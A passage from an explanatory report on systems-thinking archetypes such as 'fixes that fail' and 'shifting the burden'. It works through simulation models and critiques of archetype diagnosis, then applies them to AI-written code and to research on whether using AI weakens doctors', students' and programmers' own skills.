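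| Eventually | 20.0 | 0.20 | 40% |

The backlog falls by a third within five weeks, then takes more than two years to climb back to 20. It returns to exactly that level because the staff's own capacity stops falling only when f + k equals K. By then the staff have lost 0.3 of capacity, the same amount the outside helper added, and the organisation depends on the helper for 60 per cent of the work.

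At this point a manager might reasonably conclude that the helper no longer makes a difference and end the contract. The staff, with a capacity of 0.2, can clear only four of the 20 waiting cases in the first week or so, while ten new ones arrive. The backlog peaks at about 35 between the sixth and seventh weeks. Because the staff now do all the work, their skill recovers, and the backlog falls to about 25 after half a year and about 21 after a year.

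We can also judge the fix by the total waiting it causes or prevents, measured in case-weeks (one case waiting for one week). Compared with a steady backlog of 20, several years of help reduce waiting by about 370 case-weeks, and withdrawing the help then adds about 340, so the fix mostly postpones the waiting. That can still be worthwhile for an organisation that is in trouble now and expects to be stronger later. If the helper never leaves, the backlog never rises above 20, and the only harms are the helper's fee and the risk of losing the helper.

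The outcome changes if f exceeds K, so that the helper alone could clear more than the staff ever did. With f at 0.8, the backlog drops to about 8 and then settles at 12.5, well below the original 20. The staff's own capacity shrinks towards zero, but the improvement lasts as long as the help does, as with Meadows's smallpox vaccine. If the help ends after many years, the backlog rises to about 58 in the ninth week after it ends, then starts to fall.

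Even that figure is optimistic, because in the model, people with almost no skill can relearn the work through practice as quickly as people who are only rusty. If nobody were left who could do or teach the work, the backlog would grow by ten cases a week indefinitely.

The model's assumption about practice matters at least as much as the strength of the fix. If half of the staff's capacity needs no practice, perhaps because it consists of written procedures or good tools, the same helper with f = 0.3 leaves own capacity at about 0.39 and the backlog settles at about 14.5. The fix keeps most of its benefit. To predict whether a real fix will fail, an analyst has to find out how quickly the relevant skill fades without use and how much of it remains.

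### Tipping points

In the backlog model, own capacity always recovers once the helper leaves. Real organisations may not recover, because people under pressure take time from the very work that would rebuild their capacity. Repenning and Henderson (2010), in *Making the Numbers?*, model this with a firm that has 200 hours to divide between earning revenue now and building capability for later. Capability covers things like trained staff, well-maintained machines and a good reputation. It is a stock that wears out over about 12 months unless the firm invests in it:

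capability's rate of change = hours invested × productivity − capability / 12

Revenue depends on capability and on the hours spent earning. When revenue falls short of the target, managers move hours from investing in capability to earning. This is a symptomatic fix, and it works at once because capability takes time to wear out. Later the reduced investment lowers capability, revenue falls again, and managers move still more hours.

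Repenning and Henderson wanted to explain why this habit ruins some firms when most that practise it do well. In one simulation they temporarily raised the revenue target by 25 per cent. Managers cut investment and capability declined, but the firm recovered fully after the target returned to normal. When they raised the target by 30 per cent instead, capability fell a little further, and the firm could no longer meet even its normal target while investing enough to rebuild. Managers kept moving hours into earning revenue, so capability kept declining after the temporary increase ended.

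The firm has two stable states, one with high capability and one in which capability has collapsed, separated by a threshold. The firm gradually returns to high capability if it is above the threshold, but the managers' rule drives it towards collapse if it is below. The 25 per cent rise left the firm above the threshold, and the 30 per cent rise pushed it below.

The threshold depends on how strongly managers react. In the model, the hours spent on earning rise in proportion to (target / revenue)^γ. When revenue is 10 per cent below target, managers with γ = 1 want about 11 per cent more hours on earning, and those with γ = 4, the paper's standard value, want about 52 per cent more. The table gives the threshold for three values of γ, with the added assumption that capability and hours count equally towards revenue (each with an exponent of 0.5).

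| Strength of the managers' reaction (γ) | Threshold, as a share of healthy capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 10 | 82% |

Managers who react mildly can recover even after capability falls by more than four-fifths, but those who react very strongly risk collapse once it has fallen by about a fifth. In "fixes that fail", the strength of the fix cancelled out. Here it matters, because a stronger reaction takes more hours from the fundamental solution and so makes collapse more likely.

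How much a firm invests in ordinary times also matters. A firm that routinely invests 15 per cent too much in capability earns somewhat less but moves further from the threshold, while routinely investing too little moves it closer. If the underinvestment is severe enough, the healthy state disappears and the firm declines even without a shock.

The simulations show that one set of loops in the model can produce both harmless and ruinous outcomes, but they don't show how many real firms are near the threshold. They also assume that managers keep following the rule after they have crossed it. Repenning and Henderson accept that many managers would eventually notice, but expect them to notice late. A manager who has cut training in several bad quarters and recovered each time has good evidence that such cuts are safe, but all of it comes from periods when the firm was above the threshold.

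## How far can an archetype diagnosis be trusted?

Firms with the same feedback loops can have opposite outcomes, so recognising an archetype in an organisation doesn't settle whether its remedy will fail. The person making the diagnosis may also have misidentified the loops in the first place.

### Lane's objection

David Lane, a system dynamics researcher, has raised this difficulty in several papers. In *Reinterpreting 'generic structure'* (1996), he and Chris Smart argued that researchers were using that term for three ideas, each with its own assumptions about what carries over from one situation to another. In *Can we have confidence in generic structures?* (1998), Lane asked how much confidence each idea deserves.

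Two of the three are working models. A canonical situation model is a complete simulation of one kind of situation, which a modeller adapts to a particular case. An abstracted micro-structure is a small component with equations that produces a familiar kind of behaviour, and modellers build it into larger models. The third, the archetype, is a simplified diagram with a story attached.

Lane thinks that working models can earn scientific confidence. In the conference version of the paper, he explains that a modeller can match each part of such a model with a part of the real system, then run the model and compare the results with events. An archetype is an analogy because it has only a loose connection to the situation it describes.

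The first weakness is that an archetype's variables are vague. In the diagram of the chip factory that rushes late orders, "disruption" could mean hours spent resetting machines, orders pushed back in the queue, or the number of shipping dates changed. These may not rise and fall together, and the diagram gives no reason to prefer one of them. Someone who looks for disruption after the event will probably find some. Lane also complains that archetypes often omit the signs on the arrows and don't show which variables are stocks. The signs are easy to add, but choosing a unit for "disruption" requires deciding which effect of rushing orders the theory is about.

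The second reason is that people have to infer an archetype's behaviour by imagining how its loops will play out, whereas a computer can deduce what a set of equations implies. Lane calls this kind of inference "a highly perilous process" and thinks that relying on it arguably rejects one of the core assumptions of system dynamics. In the expediting example, the loops alone didn't imply the unhappy ending, which came from the story.

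Lane also mentions that researchers could produce new archetypes mechanically by combining balancing and reinforcing loops, moving the delays, varying which loop dominates, and then looking for real events that fit. He offers this as a research idea and expects some of the results to be useful. But if people can draw the loops first and find examples afterwards, a good fit between an archetype and a story is weak evidence that either is correct.

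Lane rates the analytical quality of archetypes as very low but their effectiveness in groups as very high. He concedes that they are "a compelling way of expressing people's ideas", that they draw groups into discussion, and that they introduce feedback to people who have never met the idea, and he wants the field to keep these benefits. The benefits matter if the managers in the room would otherwise blame one another. But the same appeal can make a group confident in a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

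Software can do part of the matching. *Towards the algorithmic detection of archetypal structures in system dynamics* (2015) proposes two algorithms that search a simulation model for four generic archetypes defined by Eric Wolstenholme, and reports tests on two existing models. With such algorithms, analysts don't have to guess whether a model contains one of these archetypes. But someone still has to build the model, and the algorithms don't show whether it resembles the organisation.

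### Archetypes as hypotheses

Another reply to Lane is that an archetype doesn't need to be a tested model if people use it only to generate hypotheses. *Using systems archetypes in public health* (Crielaard, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that the researchers in all of them acknowledged this role and suggested testing the hypotheses through simulation or real-world experiments. "Fixes that fail" was the most common diagnosis, in 15 studies, followed by "shifting the burden", in 11. One of the 29 studies identified no archetype.

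Nearly all the studies told the story and drew the feedback loops, but only nine looked at how the system behaved over time. Only five of those explicitly compared that behaviour with data, which could include interviews. Three studies turned an archetype into a simulation.

An archetype describes a sequence of events, such as relief followed by relapse, so checking a diagnosis requires evidence of behaviour over time. A story and a diagram alone don't provide that evidence. The diagram often comes from the same interviews as the story, in which case it can't confirm the story.

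Crielaard and colleagues warn that people who skip this step risk jumping to conclusions. In *Using systems archetypes to understand system behaviour and identify leverage points*, O'Mara, Crielaard and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the same team, describe a similar habit outside the archetype literature. They say most public health research goes straight from mapping a system to choosing actions, without trying to understand how the whole system behaves.

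Even specialists can disagree about which archetype a case fits. The review illustrates "fixes that fail" with a study from Nepal, in which spending more on treating non-communicable diseases reduces the diseases for a while but takes resources away from prevention. That sounds more like "shifting the burden", because the harm is to another remedy. The label affects what an analyst should look for next. Cutting treatment might eventually help if treatment itself makes people ill later, but if it only crowds out prevention, cutting it without funding prevention would leave people untreated.

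### Do archetypes help people learn or decide?

A tool that produces many wrong hypotheses could still be worth using if people who know it learn faster or decide better. There is little evidence about whether they do.

In *Application of System Archetypes in Practice*, Bureš and Racz (2016) surveyed 54 middle and top managers in large organisations in the Czech Republic. Only 22 per cent knew the term "system archetypes". The others could read a short guide, and all but one of them then said they were already familiar with archetypes. Between them, the managers reported all ten of the usual archetypes at work, with "shifting the burden" among the three most frequent.

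Bureš and Racz conclude that managers have tacit knowledge of archetypes, but their survey shows only that managers recognise archetypes easily, not that they recognise them correctly. The answers would look much the same if the stories were so broad that almost anyone could find an example. A few invented archetypes in the guide would have helped to distinguish tacit knowledge from overly broad stories, but the survey describes no such check. Some of the managers' examples also contain no loop, such as "insufficient internal communication", which was given for "accidental adversaries".

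A management game comes closer to measuring decisions. In *Shifting the burden archetype*, Bagodi and Mahanty (2015) had players run a company in the Indian two-wheeler industry and see the results of their decisions after each planning period. Players who relied on short-term measures always failed, and those who pursued fundamental solutions succeeded. Because the designers had built the archetype into the game, the results show that people fall into the trap when it exists, but not how often it occurs in real companies or whether studying the archetype beforehand would have helped the players.

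*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Systems Thinking and Simulation* (Green, Molloy and Duggan, 2022) reports a randomised trial of an online course. The course covered two environmental collapses that fit the "limits to growth" archetype: a deer herd that ate all its food and a cod fishery that caught too many fish. Everyone read an ordinary explanation of both cases. Some people also received about half an hour of material on systems thinking, some about 20 minutes of simulation exercises, and some both. This extra material used only the deer, so the questions about fish could test whether people applied the pattern to a new case.

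Simulation alone significantly improved learning. The systems thinking material took longer to work through and did not significantly improve learning on its own. Most participants said both kinds of material were very helpful, so their impressions were a poor guide to which had worked. This was one short course about a different archetype, and it tested students of a topic, not managers diagnosing their own organisation. Still, the result fits Lane's view that the useful step is working out what a structure does.

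### Who decides what is fundamental?

Which remedy counts as fundamental in a "shifting the burden" diagnosis depends on how someone has stated the problem, so even good data can't settle that choice.

For the insurance branch that sends its complex claims to head office, the fundamental solution depends on how the problem is stated. If the problem is that the branch can't settle such claims, training local adjusters is the fundamental solution and sending claims to head office is a symptomatic fix. If the problem is that customers wait too long for their money, a well-staffed team at head office could solve it just as thoroughly, and perhaps more cheaply, because complex claims are rare. A branch manager has reasons to prefer the first statement, and a finance director the second. They could agree on every arrow in the diagram and still disagree about which solution is fundamental.

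The same difficulty appears when causes form a chain, because the archetype has no rule for how far back to trace them. A software team might miss its deadlines because it has too few experienced programmers, and have too few because they keep resigning over chaotic work. Hiring is a fundamental solution compared with working overtime, but a symptomatic one compared with making the work less chaotic.

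One study in the public health review treats telehealth in rural Australia as a possible symptomatic fix. Remote appointments improve access to care now, but they may reduce the government's investment in local health workers, and they can't meet every need. A video call may be a complete solution for a patient who only wants a repeat prescription but not for someone with a broken leg, so the overall diagnosis depends on which patients the analyst has in mind.

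The labels can therefore make a policy preference look like a finding. One precaution is to describe the two remedies neutrally at first and ask questions whose answers don't depend on what the remedies are called. Does using the first remedy reduce people's effort on the second, or their ability to carry it out? Does the symptom come back when the first remedy stops? Is the first remedy likely to remain available? People can then argue openly about cost and about who would bear the risk of relying on the first remedy.

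### A procedure for testing a diagnosis

The following procedure has five steps. The first three correspond to what Crielaard and colleagues looked for in the 29 studies. The last two make it harder to keep a diagnosis that the evidence contradicts.

1. **Storyline.** State the problem, the remedy and the supposed harm, and say whose problem it is. Give each variable a unit. If nobody can say how they would count the harm, the diagnosis isn't ready to test.
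2. **Course over time.** Plot the symptom, the use of the remedy and the harm, starting well before the remedy began. For "fixes that fail", look for relief followed by relapse. For "shifting the burden", look for growing use of the remedy while people put less effort into the alternative or become less able to carry it out.
3. **Structure.** Look for separate evidence for each arrow. The arrow that closes the loop deserves special attention, because a remedy can do harm without that harm ever leading people to use more of it.
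4. **Rival explanation.** Write down another account that would produce a similar graph. Perhaps demand grew, or the problem was always going to return. Then find something that the two accounts predict differently.
5. **Refutation.** Before looking at new data, decide what observation, by what date, would show that the diagnosis is wrong.

### A test case: AI-written code

Software companies often have more requests for features and repairs than their programmers can handle. AI tools that write code are meant to shrink this backlog. But some of the code may contain faults or be hard to change later, and so create new work. If this enlarges the backlog and the company responds by using more AI, then AI-written code is a fix that fails. The symptom is the backlog and the harm is the repair work that AI-written changes cause, both measured in hours of work.

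*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm that was well placed to benefit from AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, and merging it adds the changes to the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

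The firm reached its target. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Some of the rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate from this comparison is a 1.46-fold rise. They are more confident of the direction than of the exact size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

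More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Three generations of tools together increased commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions of a program. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

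Neither study measured a backlog. He et al. had no data from the company's issue tracker, where requests for work accumulate, so we can't check whether the backlog shrank and then grew again, as the archetype predicts. Even the initial relief is an assumption, because a company that delivers twice as many changes could still fall further behind if its managers respond by approving three times as many requests.

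#### Is the repair work growing?

The evidence is better that AI strained the checks that might catch faulty code. At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews filled much of the gap.

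This may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that humans usually reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators" had a review rate below 30 per cent. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI use, so part of the difference came from who they were or how they worked.

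Less review does not necessarily lead to more faults. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. They also point out that the merge rate is a weak indicator of quality once review itself has become more lenient or automated.

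Bug fixes are harder to interpret. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 2.1 times for new features and 1.8 times for all pull requests. This could mean that AI-written code is creating more bugs, or that AI has given developers time to reduce the backlog of old ones, as the company hoped. They can't tell which, because they don't know when the faults entered the code. They also classified the pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which may have affected the count.

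They did check whether developers soon had to repair their own AI-written work. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored pull request was merged, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden wave of faults, but the check would miss a fault that appeared two months later or one that somebody else repaired.

The main weakness of all these measures is timing. The AI-authored share rose fastest after a new AI model came out in November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. As the model earlier in this report showed, a failing fix looks just like a successful one until the side effects arrive.

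Other research on the delayed harm is divided. He et al. cite studies that found AI-generated code adds technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no maintainability penalty when developers took over code that others had written with AI help.

An increase in repair work doesn't by itself show that the fix has failed. Suppose a team delivers 100 changes a month and each change leads to 0.2 later repairs of about the same size. In the long run, 20 of the 100 changes are repairs and 80 are new work. With AI, the team delivers 200 changes, and each leads to 0.3 repairs. Repairs triple to 60, but new work also rises, to 140. Repairs would have to reach 0.6 per change before new work fell back to 80. At the company He and colleagues studied, features grew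 faster than pull requests as a whole, which suggests that it had not reached that point, though this doesn't show what will happen as the code ages.

#### A bottleneck as the rival explanation

Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise in releases without invoking a repair loop. AI speeds up coding, but people still have to review the code and prepare releases, and their slower work limits the final output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work.

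Their model has several stages, but a version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise output to no more than 1.26.

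A bottleneck limits the benefit of AI but doesn't create new work. If it is the only problem, the gain should be modest but lasting, and adding reviewers should increase it. If AI-written code is a fix that fails, the gain should shrink as repairs accumulate, even in a company with plenty of reviewers. The present data fit a bottleneck well, but they can't rule out a repair loop alongside it, partly because Demirer and colleagues could measure software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

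| Link in the "fixes that fail" diagram | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A larger backlog leads to more use of AI | Untested. At He and colleagues' company, use grew after an order from management, with no limit on spending |
| More use of AI leads to more code | Supported by both studies |
| More code leads to a smaller backlog | Untested. Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller rise in releases than in code |
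| More use of AI leads to less human review of each change | Supported at He and colleagues' company, mixed across 224 organisations |
| AI-written code leads, after a delay, to more repair work | Largely untested. Short-term measures show no sudden drop in quality |
| More repair work leads to more use of AI | Untested |

A company could test the whole loop by recording its backlog in hours every month and tracing each repair to the change that made it necessary. If the diagnosis is right, the backlog will fall and then climb back to its old level or higher, and repairs to AI-written code will account for much of the climb. Suppose the company allows two years from when AI starts writing most of its code. It should drop the diagnosis if the backlog is still well below its old level by then, or if it has climbed because of new requests rather than repairs.

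"Shifting the burden" is another possible diagnosis, because automated reviews increased while humans reviewed a smaller share of the code. But the typical reviewer at He and colleagues' company still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the extra reviews were mostly approvals without comment. Reviewers therefore got about as much practice at commenting as before, spread over much more code. The data don't show whether they still understood that code well enough to review it without the automated tools.

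## Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

Testing whether programmers can still review code without automated tools requires taking the tools away, because output figures measure the person and the tool together. Researchers have now run such tests on doctors, school students, undergraduates, programmers and paid volunteers. The results are relevant to the loss of capacity described in "shifting the burden".

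### Losing a skill and never learning it

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" for the decline of a skill through disuse and "never-skilling" for the failure to acquire a skill that should have formed. It also uses "mis-skilling" for learning something flawed that passes for competence.

Losing a skill and never learning it require different evidence. To show a loss, a researcher has to show that people who once had the skill now do the task worse on their own than they used to, ideally alongside a comparison group that kept working without AI. To show that people failed to learn, a researcher only needs to compare beginners who used AI with beginners who didn't. The AI users may still have learned something, but less than the others.

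A tool can also make people perform worse without weakening their skills. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading explanations from an AI diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation. The AI's errors caused the lower accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show how well the same students would have diagnosed the next patient alone. A more accurate tool would solve this problem, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill.

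An organisation loses capacity when its staff forget skills, and also when new staff never learn them. If the experienced adjusters at an insurance branch forget how to settle complex claims, the branch has a problem immediately. If its trainees never learn how, the problem appears when the experienced adjusters retire, even though no individual has forgotten anything.

Surveys of AI use can't distinguish between these cases. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. The findings rest largely on self-reported use and confidence. Respondents also solved four mathematics problems, and their accuracy was 95 per cent on the easiest and 48 per cent on the hardest. These scores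 don't measure change over time, respondents were free to use ChatGPT, and there was no comparison group, so the study documents the spread of AI but not a decline in skill.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence of a lost skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

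Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the study's figures and found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

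The margin of error on the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A bigger concern is that other things may have changed over the same months, such as the season or the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and the decline remained, but they could only adjust for what had been recorded.

A Norwegian trial has since tested doctors after taking the software away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and adenomas are one kind.)

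| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors is mostly an illusion, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, and all three had been below the group's average from the start. The other four barely changed, from 37.5 to 38.8 per cent. Even this could hide a loss, because about 17 months separated the typical first-phase and last-phase examinations, and doctors early in their careers would normally improve with that much practice.

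Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen as low as about 23 per cent or risen as high as about 31 per cent. The estimated decline in Poland is just outside that range, but the Polish estimate also has a wide margin of error, and the two ranges overlap.

Both results could also be correct, because the two teams tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were using AI in some examinations and not in others during the same months. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and were practising unaided every working day. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, and so may have kept practising their own skills while using it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists disliked its sound signal.

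Other colonoscopy studies are more favourable to AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady after the software arrived, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors could improve over three years for many other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, linked AI in early training to higher-quality colonoscopies later. It included only six endoscopists, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

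Losing a skill would still matter for the experienced doctors in Norway, because the software added nothing to their work that could make up for a decline. It may not matter for their less experienced colleagues, if the software is always available and finds more than they would.

### Learning less with AI

Randomised experiments are easier to run on learning, since researchers can give beginners something new to learn and test them within the hour. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known of these experiments, found that students at a Turkish high school who practised with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it.

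Nearly a thousand students took part, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions during the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students practised on material that they had already covered in class and then sat an exam with no resources at all. For the practice, Bastani and colleagues randomly gave them one of three kinds of help:

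- a plain chat interface to GPT-4
- a tutor version of GPT-4, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers
- only the textbook and course notes

Students who used the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on the exam. Those who used the tutor version did 127 per cent better on the practice problems and about the same on the exam. With both versions, practice scores were a poor guide to how much students had learned.

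According to the conversation logs, the plain chatbot did harm because students often asked it for solutions and copied them. Students used the tutor version to get help or to check their own attempts. The students who copied solutions did not think they had learned less.

The chatbot group scored lower than students who had done the practice themselves. We would expect that if the chatbot group had simply missed the practice, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone lost knowledge. It also doesn't show whether the gap lasted, because the exam came straight after the practice.

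#### Programmers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on 52 working programmers, most with at least four years' experience. The programmers were set two tasks that required Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

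Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which was probably good practice.

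The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Quiz scores varied more with how people used the assistant than with whether they had it. Four programmers who had it write all their code finished in about 20 minutes and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took about 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent, close to the score of the group without AI. But these groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better scorers may have been more curious to begin with.

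Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the quiz results show a failure to learn a new skill. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, and the programmers might have caught up after a week of real work. Shen and Tamkin also gave them reasons to neglect learning by telling them to work as fast as they could and paying a flat fee. But Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses from tools that write code with fewer questions from the user, since composing a question takes some thought.

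#### Too much help, or too little?

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tested how well 132 adults could put six objects in the right order from a set of logical clues. Everyone was tested without AI before and after a period in which some had AI help. The "AI" was a simulation that always revealed the correct position of either one object or three, for a small deduction in points.

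Most people improved, and the median rose from 1.9 correctly placed objects per minute in the first test to 3.4 in the last. On average, people who could ask for three positions ended up about as good as those who had no help. People who could ask for only one did somewhat worse, although the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.08).

A second analysis looks worse for AI. People who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles later placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0 for people with similar first-test results who had never asked. They also took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. But Wu and colleagues randomly assigned only the kind of help, and people chose how much of it to use. People with similar first-test results can still differ in patience, and less patient people may both ask for more help and learn less. The comparison between randomly assigned groups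 is more reliable, and it found no average harm from the more generous help.

That average may combine gains for some people with losses for others. With three positions available, the later gap between people who started above and below the median was nearly twice as wide as without AI. People who started out weaker also tended to ask for help sooner and more often.

#### Two and a half years in Chinese schools

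These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but harm from disuse might take years to appear. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary school students in a county in central China. In June 2025, the students reported when they had started using AI. The study compared how students' results changed after they started with how results changed over the same months among students who never started.

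After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 per cent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Entrance exam scores fell by 18 per cent for college and 24 per cent for high school, but the full decline took about two years to appear. If the estimates are right, a short study would miss most of this decline.

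The weakness is that the students chose whether and when to use AI. A teenager who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI to get the homework done, and their exam results would have fallen even without it. The comparison group was also unusual, because by 2025 only about a fifth of students had never used AI.

The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. The estimated fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over seven to nine subjects narrows this spread, and that the effect is about half as large when measured against the spread in a single subject. Even then, it would be very large for something that changed only how students did their homework.

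The differences among AI users are more persuasive than the overall figure. About 81 per cent of them finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI did the work. This group accounts for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams, and they hadn't been better students beforehand. This fits the Turkish result, where the harm came from skipping practice.

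Strömberg and colleagues think that exam scores may fall gradually because a student who hasn't learned one topic finds the next one harder to absorb. If so, failing to learn would also reduce a student's capacity to learn later, which is close to what the archetype describes. More encouragingly, the fall in scores associated with five months of AI use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025, so students or teachers may have been adapting.

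### Giving up sooner

Some experiments have found a decline in performance on tasks that most participants could already do. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults for three randomised experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 for most of the session, then lost it without warning and were given three more questions to answer alone. The others worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any question and weren't penalised for wrong answers.

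| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group / others | Skipped without AI: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could solve three with the AI's help. So they excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked without AI and only 6 of the 191 who had it, which removed more of the weakest people from the comparison group. For the second experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6.

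Even 6 points is surprising after a session of about 15 minutes, because adults don't forget fractions that quickly. The people without AI had just warmed up by working through 11 more problems. The AI group may also have been less willing to make an effort, which would explain the skipped questions. If so, the experiments partly measured something like loss of pressure within one person, who still had the ability but now saw less point in working unaided.

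In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. These people later solved 65 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Both sets of people had done about equally well in the test beforehand. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, so we can't be sure that asking for hints would have protected the others.

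Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder and they turn to AI again. This would be a reinforcing loop. But the experiments tested people only once, right after a single session, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

People also may not need to do fractions by hand. They have given up many skills to calculators without obvious harm. Liu and colleagues reply that children need fractions to learn algebra, even if they later leave the arithmetic to a machine. That is a good argument for protecting practice in schools, but their participants were adults, and an accountant loses very little by getting slower at fractions.

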